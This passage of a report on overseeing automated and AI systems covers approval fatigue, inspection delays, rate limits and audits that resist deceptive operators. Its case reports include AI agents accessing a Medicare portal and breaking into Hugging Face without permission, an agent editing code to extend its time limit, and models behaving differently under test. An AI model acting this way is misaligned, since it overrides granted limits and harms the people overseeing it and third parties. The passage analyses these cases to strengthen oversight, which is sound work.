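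Even with good information, reviewers have trouble noticing omissions. *For the record* explains that a clinician has to recognise that something is absent, whereas a wrong word is there on the page to correct. The benefits reviewer has the same difficulty when a child is missing from the data feed, and would have to ask the claimant or check another record to find out.

Doctors who answer patients' messages can also ignore the system. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system used only 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them between October 2023 and August 2024. The AI also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read for no benefit.

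The low figure may reflect the time it takes to edit drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which found that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. A doctor who finds a draft poor can write the reply from scratch instead. Low use shows that people with a convenient alternative don't automatically accept what a system gives them, though it doesn't prove that doctors catch the mistakes in the drafts they do send. The benefits reviewer has no such alternative, because the system's decision takes effect unless the reviewer does the extra work of changing it.

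### Approval fatigue

Users of AI agents tend to stop paying close attention when they have to approve one step after another, which is known as approval fatigue.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user's position makes this almost inevitable. The user wants the agent to finish a task and is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe. To do that properly, the user would need to remember the agent's plan, understand what it has already done and foresee what the next action could damage. Pausing to think about this delays the user's own work, whereas a benefits reviewer gains nothing personally from a faster refusal.

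Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning while it was running, and one who did described "eyeballing" it. The developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. Intervening also wasn't easy. One developer found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so he would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over.

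Before the agent started, many of the developers listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it, and divided large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the developers monitored so little, since a small task is soon finished and they can look at the result. Waiting to check the result seems sensible for code that a developer can test before using it, but it is much riskier when an agent can send money or delete records, because the damage may happen during the run.

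Most of this evidence comes from interviews and users' own accounts, which show that attention lapses but not how many harmful actions users approve as a result.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how user fatigue could make the agents themselves worse. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and a tired user may approve anything with a confident summary. If the developer treats those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next user's review even less thorough. They present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something measured in a deployed agent.

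Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that the problem will fade as users gain experience, as happened when people learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Whether users adapt probably depends on whether they find out about their mistakes. A developer whose program crashes learns to read that kind of change more carefully, but a benefits reviewer who approves a wrong refusal may never find out.

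The simplest way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for fewer approvals. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, of which two are dangerous. If fixed rules let 90 harmless ones through, the user sees only ten requests, and one in five is dangerous instead of one in fifty. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits, and also recommend grouping related actions so that the user can judge them together. The rules then become critical, because the user will never see a dangerous request that the rules let through.

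### Deciding before seeing the output

To prevent anchoring, an organisation can have reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's. This also leaves a record of when and how the output changed their minds.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's output doesn't stop them from deferring to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists classified mammograms, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answers. When they changed a classification, their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI having pointed to something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI, so they may have become surer of an answer without looking at the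 image again.

At the benefits agency, reviewers who decide alone get 3% of claims wrong, compared with the system's 1%. If the agency used the reviewers' answers for the 60,000 claims they can read, it would get 1,800 of them wrong instead of 600. To avoid this, it would have to give the roughly 2,400 disagreements to another person. The method is therefore a poor choice where reviewers are less accurate than the system and nobody is available to settle disagreements. It works better where reviewers have evidence that the system lacks.

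### Deliberate friction

Friction means making reviewers think before they can approve a decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds, or offering several options instead of a single recommendation. The benefits agency could hide the system's figure until the reviewer has typed in the claimant's income from the payslips. The reviewer would struggle to do this without opening the file, and software could immediately compare the two numbers.

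Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but don't test them, and they acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Friction can also become routine, because a reviewer who has to answer the same question for every file will soon paste in a standard answer. It makes more sense to reserve the extra step for decisions that could do serious harm, such as stopping someone's only income, and to ask for a fact that differs from case to case.

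Attaching explanations is a gentler alternative, but in the experiments described earlier they mostly failed to help people catch wrong advice.

### Rotation and practice

Breaks and shifts can reduce tiredness, but they can't help reviewers find errors that aren't visible in the output. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, so that they keep the skills they need for checking.

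An agency can also use unassisted work to estimate the system's error rate. If each of the ten reviewers spent one day a week deciding claims without seeing the system's answers, they would decide 12,000 claims a year this way. The estimate would be good if the agency drew those claims at random and had someone settle the disagreements between the reviewers and the system. Reviewers would, however, have only four days a week for the doubtful claims.

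### Training and feedback

Telling people about automation bias doesn't reliably eliminate it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The Joint Research Centre's professionals followed the generic model even though the researchers had warned them about it.

A warning to be suspicious doesn't show reviewers which outputs to suspect. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, some of whom asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The interviewees also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so fairness training may achieve little if managers reward something else.

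The benefits agency could train its reviewers on real files in which the system had failed, such as claims where it left out a child or mishandled an unusual pension, and show them where the evidence was. It could also tell them each month which of their overrides had later proved wrong. Spatola recommends checking whether people can still detect failures after repeated use, because a test straight after training would miss the reliance that develops later.

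### A second opinion on overrides

Most of these remedies aim to raise h, but at the benefits agency a high f does more damage. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing the overrides, mainly to detect bias. Such reviews also work well against ordinary mistakes.

Suppose 167 reviewers check all million claims with h = 50% and f = 1%. They will propose 14,900 overrides, of which 5,000 are right and 9,900 are wrong. If a second reviewer confirms 90% of the good overrides and 10% of the bad ones (illustrative rates), 4,500 corrections and 990 new errors go through. The number of wrong decisions falls to 6,490 instead of rising to 14,900, and the second review requires about two and a half extra reviewers. The second reviewers would need to be different people with no stake in defending the first answer.

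This arrangement doesn't correct the 5,000 errors that the first reviewers approve. It also makes overriding the system more trouble than approving its decisions, so some reviewers may stop proposing changes. The agency could offset this by sending a few approvals for a second reading as well, so that reviewers can't avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the system.

### Pay, targets and monitoring

An insurer that wants careful reviews can't pay its doctors by the number of denials they sign. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume and keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the decision. That separation is nearly impossible for the user of an AI agent, because the person who approves each step is usually the one who wants the task done.

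Managers can also look for signs that attention is slipping. Reviewers may have stopped reading closely if they spend less and less time on each file while approving the same share, or if they take no longer over complicated cases than over easy ones. But they may just have become faster with practice, so a manager would need to check some of their work or plant known errors before drawing a conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that the measures lose their value once they become targets. For example, a reviewer who knows that the agency tracks time per file can leave a file open without reading it.

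## Choosing when to inspect: before or after a decision takes effect

Even if the benefits agency's reviewers work carefully, an error they find in June may come from a fault that began in March. The damage depends on how soon after the first wrong output someone stops the fault.

### Where the time goes

This delay, or latency, has five parts. The agency has to select an affected file for inspection, a reviewer has to examine it, someone has to recognise that the system is at fault, the news has to reach a person with authority to act, and that person has to stop the fault. If a fault produces r wrong outputs a day and the five steps take t₁ to t₅ days, the total by the time it stops is roughly

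harm ≈ r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅).

Suppose a software update makes the benefits system overlook a second child in 20 claims every working day, on top of its usual errors. The times in the table are illustrative, except the 15 days needed to recognise the fault, which are calculated below.

| Step | Working days | Wrong decisions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting (the agency draws a sample every fortnight) | 5 | 100 |
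| Examining (files wait for a free reviewer) | 5 | 100 |
| Recognising that the errors share a cause | 15 | 300 |
| Escalating | 3 | 60 |
| Stopping (the supplier writes and installs a fix) | 7 | 140 |
| Total | 35 | 700 |

Hiring more reviewers to halve the wait for examination would prevent 50 wrong decisions, while halving the time needed to recognise the fault would prevent 150.

Counting wrong decisions understates the harm from delay when each mistake does more harm the longer it stands. Families affected on the first day have been underpaid for 35 working days when the fix arrives, while those affected on the last day have been underpaid for hardly any time. The average is 17.5 days, or 12,250 days of underpayment across the 700 families. If the delay doubled to 70 days, the number of wrong decisions would double, but the days of underpayment would quadruple.

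### The first error that reviewers catch

If reviewers inspect a random share s of outputs and notice a share h of the errors they see, they catch any given error with probability s·h. The probability that the first one they catch is error number n is (1 − s·h)ⁿ⁻¹ × s·h, and the average value of n is

1/(s·h).

The agency's reviewers inspect 6% of claims. If they notice half of the errors in those claims, the first error they catch will be, on average, the 33rd that occurs. If they inspected only 1% of claims, it would be the 200th. With 20 new errors a day, the 33rd occurs on the second day and the 200th at the end of the second week. But one time in twenty, reviewers who inspect 6% of claims will miss the first 98 errors, and reviewers who inspect 1% will miss nearly the first 600.

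Catching one of these errors seldom reveals the fault, because reviewers find ordinary errors all the time. The ten reviewers read about 270 claims a day in total. At the usual error rate of 1%, about 2.7 of those are wrong, and the reviewers notice 1.35. The new fault adds 0.6 a day to the errors they notice, which raises the weekly total from about seven to about ten. That would alarm nobody, because roughly one ordinary week in seven has ten or more. The extra errors take about 15 working days to exceed twice the normal random variation (9 extra errors on top of the usual 20 or so, which have a standard deviation of 4.5).

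Reviewers can detect a problem much sooner if they record the kind of error. If they normally find an overlooked child only a couple of times a year, three in one week will stand out. On average, the third one they catch is the 100th the system makes, so they can detect the problem after five working days instead of 15. However, the three files will probably go to three different reviewers, so someone has to compare their notes.

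### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of its trading software for about 45 minutes, which eventually cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes what happened.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician began installing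 the new code on 27 July but missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had any mechanism to stop it. In response to 212 customer orders, the software made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

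The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half of warning before any harm, but nobody examined them. Once trading began, senior staff quickly saw a large position building in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost immediately. Staff had to rely on a monitoring screen that showed trades only after they had happened, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits or raise an alarm.

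The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't tell where the new ones came from. They tried to find the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started on those as well. They could have disconnected the software without knowing the cause, but Knight had no guidance on when to do so. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute of trading.

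Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets (SEC, 2013). Knight had reviewed its controls before the accident. According to the SEC's order, it listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order software itself malfunctioned.

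### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

| Date (Australian Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
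| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, rates the impact as "low" and takes the portal offline |
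| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent gained access. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice and another 29 to tell the agency, which took five more to close the portal. The agent had finished long before then and was not causing new harm every day, but anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

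OpenAI's account of what the agent had accessed also changed. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials (such as passwords), and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September also mentioned no access to credentials. Later that month, News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI still said it had found no access to individual patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

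OpenAI had asked the agent for spending per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria, and a reviewer could not have learned any of this from a plausible figure.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it was reviewing earlier runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In that case, OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the intrusion. A technical report by OpenAI gives these dates:

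- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that agents had compromised an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline the same day and resumed the tests on 7 July.
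- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. The next day it connected this with the intrusion, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents. It informed the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and, as Newsday reported, already suspected that the agent came from a leading AI company. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

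OpenAI detected the intrusion eight days after it started, but the alert of 27 June had come two weeks before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. In terms of the five steps, staff had examined the activity but had not recognised what it meant or passed it on to the right people. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

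Some of this is easier to see in hindsight. Suspicious activity is normal during a test of hacking abilities, so the responders had trouble recognizing what was unusual, as a benefits reviewer would on finding one more wrong claim among the usual ones. In July, the agents reached the internet through a different weakness from the one they had used earlier, so stopping the June test might not have prevented the intrusion. But OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

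### Inspecting before, during and after

*The Oversight Fallacy* compares three ways to oversee AI agents: steering (setting an agent's limits and instructions before it starts), real-time monitoring (watching and intervening while it works) and post-hoc auditing (reconstructing afterwards what it did). Passi and Singh find that most research concentrates on auditing, which often reveals a failure only after it has happened. The table adds a fourth method, approving each output before it takes effect, and applies all four to the benefits agency.

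| Method | Main cost | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Someone has to foresee what could go wrong | Failures that the limits cover |
| Approval before effect | A quarter of an hour per claim, while the claimant waits | The wrong decision itself |
| Live monitoring | Staff or software on watch whenever the system runs | Further wrong decisions in the same run |
| Later review | A quarter of an hour per claim, but no wait | Repetition, and any harm that the agency can still undo |

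Approval and later review take the same amount of reading, so the choice between them depends on how much harm the wait for approval does. Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of errors that reviewers catch, d the harm of making one claimant wait, and D the extra harm when the agency corrects an error late instead of preventing it. Approval is better when e·h·D is greater than d. With e = 1% and h = 50%, D has to be more than 200 times d, because 200 claimants wait for every error that the reviewers catch. If the wait does each claimant harm equivalent to £2, approval is worthwhile when late correction does more than £400 of extra harm. An eviction easily exceeds that, but a small underpayment that the agency can make up next month does not. It would therefore make sense to require approval before stopping someone's whole income, and to review small adjustments after they take effect.

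Live monitoring is good at detecting large faults. If the agency's system decides 4,500 claims a day and normally refuses 900 of them, an update that wrongly refused one in ten eligible people would add 360 refusals a day. Software that counted refusals would show this within an hour or two, before anyone had read a file. But the same count would never reveal the fault with second children, because the system underpays those families rather than refusing them.

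Passi and Singh say that monitoring an agent is harder than auditing one because the user has to make sense of the same mass of detail while the agent keeps working and changing its plan. They want designers to show users a few signs of trouble that they can act on in time, instead of everything the software can display. In their view, successful intervention also depends on understanding what the system can do, seeing what it is doing and having real control over it. They write that a pause button is useless "unless the user can tell what the agent has done". Developers of the agents they observed tended to provide ways to intervene while neglecting to help users understand the agent or see what it was doing.

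Passi and Singh doubt that better agents will make monitoring easier, because people tend to miss rare failures. Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents interact, the people overseeing them may become overloaded before they can intervene. Asking users for more approvals would not solve this, because they already experience approval fatigue.

Steering avoids the need to catch mistakes before they take effect, but it prevents only failures that someone has anticipated. Passi and Singh divide it into configuration, such as restricting which folders an agent can open or how much computing time it can use, and guidance, such as agreeing on a plan with the agent. A folder restriction still works if the user stops paying attention, while guidance depends on the agent following it. Both require the user to know the work well enough to predict how it could go wrong, so Passi and Singh want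 the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility.

### Holding periods and reversible actions

A holding period gives people time to find mistakes before a decision takes effect. Suppose the fault with second children reduces payments that families already receive, and the agency waits 20 working days before making any reduction. If it still takes 35 days to find and stop the fault, only the 300 wrong decisions from the first 15 days will have taken effect, instead of all 700. The agency can cancel the other 400 before those families lose anything.

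If the agency keeps paying the old amount during the hold, an existing claimant is safe, but a new claimant has no old amount and waits longer for the first payment. Continuing to pay also costs money. If the agency stops 50,000 claims a year, each worth £100 a week, a four-week hold costs £20 million a year, nearly all of which goes to people who are no longer entitled to it. A one-week hold would cost £5 million. Reading all 50,000 files would take 12,500 of the ten reviewers' 15,000 hours, so they could just about do this during a one-week hold if cases arrived evenly through the year. If nobody reads the files, the hold only postpones the harm. Some businesses can't wait. For example, a stockbroker that held every order for a day would be trading on yesterday's prices.

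If actions are reversible, work can continue without a wait. An agent can edit a copy of a file instead of the original, or move records to a bin that the agency empties after 30 days. This works well for data that stay in one place, but less well once other people have acted on the output. If a second agency has cancelled a family's free school meals because of a wrong refusal, restoring the original record will not restore the meals. Unauthorised access to information is also impossible to reverse. OpenAI, for example, could delete its copies of the Medicare files but could not undo the access.

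Reversing a change can also go wrong. Knight's staff were trying to restore an earlier, working version of their software when they spread the fault from one server to eight. An organisation that relies on reversing changes should practise doing so before an emergency.

### Rate limits and automatic stops

A rate limit caps how many actions a system can take in a given time, which puts a ceiling on r in the formula for harm. It therefore helps even when every step of the inspection is slow. It works best for actions that are normally rare. If an agent usually deletes two or three records a day and its limit is ten a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for a week can destroy at most 70 records.

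A limit on common actions helps much less. Suppose the benefits agency caps refusals at 1,000 a day, just above the usual 900, and a faulty update raises them to 1,260, of which 360 are wrong because of the fault. The cap holds back 260 refusals for a reviewer to read, whether or not they are wrong, so about 286 of the 1,000 that go out will still be wrong because of the fault. The agency would do better to stop all refusals when it reaches the cap, until someone has read a few of them.

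Limits also have to cover the combined activity of all the groups or agents in an organisation. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they did not count orders still waiting to be filled, and it had no firm-wide limit that could block new orders. Similarly, a limit of ten deletions per agent gives little protection to an organisation that runs a thousand agents.

An automatic stop halts a system when a measurement crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to understand why. Knight had such stops for some of one trading group's strategies, but none for the software that failed. Knight also had an automatic limit on order prices, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 that set off the accident.

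The threshold is difficult to choose. If the agency stops its system whenever a daily count rises three standard deviations above its mean, chance alone will cause a stop about once in 740 working days (assuming the counts follow a normal distribution). If it watches 100 unrelated counts this way, it will have a false stop about every seven or eight working days, and its managers will be tempted to raise the thresholds or switch the stops off. Stopping can also do harm, because nobody is paid while a benefits system is switched off. The agency needs a safe fallback, such as repeating last month's payments, before it stops the system on suspicion.

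The system must also be unable to change its own limits. Passi and Singh describe tests of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran over the time allowed, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit enforced by separate software that the system has no permission to edit would be harder to evade.

After a system is stopped, someone has to decide when to restart it. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, made some changes and resumed its tests two days later, before the responsible leaders had understood the agents' messages. The intrusion into Hugging Face began four days after the tests resumed. A rule keeping the system off until someone had explained the cause would have prolonged the pause, but it would also make managers more reluctant to stop a system that earns money every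 hour.

Reid and colleagues point out that when agents work across organisations, no single organisation can control the whole arrangement. OpenAI could stop its agents, but only Services Australia could close the Medicare portal. OpenAI's warning lay unread for a day and a half in an inbox for public tip-offs. The agency's security centre was staffed around the clock, so a direct line to it could have removed most of that delay.

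## Inspecting systems that respond to being inspected

Inspecting outputs promptly achieves little if inspectors see different outputs from everyone else. This is the problem of adaptation. A dishonest operator can show inspectors different outputs from those the public gets. Adaptation can also happen without anyone being dishonest. Training can push a system towards whatever reviewers approve, whether or not it is right, and a model can behave differently when it detects a test.

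### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From the 2009 model year to 2015, Volkswagen sold about 480,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. Regulators ran that test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation (2015), the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to tell when a test was under way. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

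The laboratory's measurements were accurate, so repeating them would have produced more passing results. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put portable emissions equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment and the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

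The road tests revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did little. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators would not approve its 2016 models. The study had come out about 16 months earlier.

### Meta's Ad Library

Meta's case is less clear-cut, because the improvement it showed regulators was partly real. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and runs a public database of their ads, called the Ad Library. In December 2025 Reuters described internal Meta documents about the library, in an article that the insurance magazine Carrier Management republished. In 2024 Japanese regulators, upset about a flood of ads for investment scams and fake celebrity endorsements, searched the library to see how well Meta was dealing with them. Meta feared that Japan would force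 it to verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

According to the documents, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scams in the library. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. One memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. The documents describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A prominent Japanese legislator said in an interview that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then added the method to a playbook for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

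Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that removing scam ads from the library was misleading. He said Meta was also removing them from its systems overall, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that each deletion could protect someone. But suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, the number of scam ads found by the searches falls by 100%, while the true number falls by only 10%. The drop in users' reports is better evidence because victims don't find scams by typing the regulators' keywords, although Meta counts those reports itself. A regulator could have checked by searching for words it had never used, or by looking at complaints to the police.

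European regulators have since taken up the wider question of whether Meta does enough about scam ads. In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that it does not, and that this breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). The Commission's announcement focused on how Meta assesses and reduces the risk. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

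### Two changed answers in 400

An operator that can see which queries belong to an audit may need to change very few answers to pass. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum number in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*.

Suppose an auditor sends the benefits agency's system 400 test claims, 200 from each of two districts, and fails the system if the refusal rates differ by more than five percentage points. The system refuses 44 of the northern claims (22%) and 32 of the southern ones (16%), a gap of six points. Each changed answer moves one district's rate by half a point, so if the operator reports two northern refusals as approvals, the gap falls to five points and the system passes.

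In general, the operator has to change at least

m = (d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up, where d is the true gap, ε is the largest gap the auditor allows, and n_min is the number of queries in the smaller group. In the example, m = 0.01 × 200 = 2. Small groups make cheating easier. If only 40 of the 400 claims came from the north, hiding an excess of five points would take two changed answers instead of ten.

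With 400 claims, chance alone often moves the gap by about four points, so an excess of one point would be weak evidence anyway. A larger audit measures the gap more precisely, but the operator can still hide a one-point excess by falsifying the same 0.5% of the answers, or 200 out of 40,000.

One defence is to include queries for which the auditor already knows the system's real answer. Godinot and colleagues call them canaries. The agency's auditor could copy the details of real claims from people who have shared their decision letters. If the operator changes m of the n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the probability of catching at least one false answer is

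1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

Here q is the probability that the operator cannot tell a canary from any other query. If the operator can spot the canaries, q is 0 and the operator will answer them honestly. The table uses 400 queries and 40 canaries.

| Answers changed | Chance of detection if q = 1 | Chance of detection if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 10% |
| 10 | 64% | 40% |
| 20 | 87% | 64% |

Canaries work well when a system has changed many of its answers, but poorly when it has changed only a few. The formula treats the canaries as independent draws, which is accurate enough when there are few of them. By an exact count, an auditor would have to know about 310 of the 400 answers beforehand to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of two changed answers, so the audit would reveal little new.

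### Why one source is not enough

Suppose the agency's supplier runs two models. It uses an even-handed one to answer auditors' queries and another, which refuses far more people in the north, to decide real claims. An auditor with access only to the supplier's audit interface would get the same records from an honest supplier that used the even-handed model for everyone. No test of those records can therefore distinguish the two cases, and another million queries would only describe the even-handed model more precisely.

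Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues make this argument formally in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. "Fairwashing" means making an unfair system look fair. Their remedy is essentially what caught Volkswagen, a second source of evidence that the operator doesn't control. For an online platform, this could be the pages that ordinary users see. They cite researchers who found significant differences between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections. Such a difference can also come from a technical fault, so it needs explaining but doesn't prove deception.

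Two sources rarely match perfectly. An audit interface may have a gender field while the public site shows only a first name. In a simulation based on American census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed gender from names with 94.2% accuracy. At that accuracy, even an honest operator would produce about seven mismatches in 127 cross-checks, so the auditor should be suspicious only if there are more than about 12.

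The simulated operator's real model gave women favourable results at 24% of the rate for men, but the rule required at least 80%. To look compliant, the operator reported 32% of women's unfavourable results as favourable. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checks detected this 70% of the time, and using about 340 detected it every time. These figures are a poor rule of thumb. The paper's formula makes detection almost certain if 32% of all 127 cross-checked answers are false, so the 70% must depend on details of the simulation, perhaps that only some women's results were falsified.

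The method assumes that the operator can't recognise the auditor on the public site either. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by changing their network addresses and imitating ordinary users. They also have to measure the accuracy of their guesses with outside data, such as a national census, because an operator that supplies the error rate itself can claim just enough error to cover its false answers.

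The benefits agency has no public site that displays its decisions, but its claimants have decision letters. An auditor could ask a random sample of claimants for their letters and compare them with what the audit interface returns for the same claims. Some people won't reply, and those who do may not be typical, but the supplier couldn't edit the letters afterwards.

### Private knowledge of the right answers

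Without a second source, an auditor can still compare the system's answers with what a competent system would produce. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor suspects manipulation if the system makes more errors than good systems normally do. An operator that turns refusals into approvals just to even up approval rates will usually get more cases wrong.

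The auditor has to keep the cases and the permitted number of errors secret, because an operator that knows them can choose false answers that look both even-handed and accurate enough. The method also assumes that an honest operator's system will always stay within the permitted number, so an honest operator with an inaccurate system could look dishonest.

The method fails completely if the correct answers give both groups equal rates. If an operator then equalizes its rates with as few changes as possible, its answers end up no further from the correct ones, and the auditor has no reason to be suspicious.

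In experiments with employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, operators could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 cases. The gap an operator could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four set-ups they illustrate, which involved deciding whether the person in a photograph was smiling. Good models make few mistakes on that task because it is easy, so false answers stand out. In the other set-ups, the operator could hide at least some false answers among the ordinary errors. Deciding whether a claimant is fit for work is probably more like these harder tasks, while adding up payslips is closer to the smile task.

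### Hiding the questions

The operator in the 400-claim example could cheat so easily because it knew which answers counted. The protocol in Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper keeps the operator from knowing this when it records its answers. The operator and auditor agree on a large pool of cases, say 2,000, and the operator records its system's answer to every one. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them. The auditor then picks 400 cases at random and fetches only those answers.

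To keep its choice secret, the auditor uses a technique called private information retrieval. Roughly, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the answer it wants and a 0 in every other position. The operator's computer multiplies this list by the stored answers without decrypting it, and returns a result that only the auditor can read. Because the computer processes every stored answer in the same way, the operator doesn't learn which one the auditor received. One existing version took about 0.12 seconds to make a retrieval from a gigabyte of data.

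An operator that wants to be confident of passing now has to falsify answers across the whole pool. Godinot and colleagues calculated how often canaries would expose an operator trying to hide half of its system's gap. For records on criminal defendants, grouped by race, 20 canaries would expose it 37% of the time in an ordinary audit and 60% of the time with the hidden set. For a collection of social media posts in which the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, even 50 canaries would raise the detection rate only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

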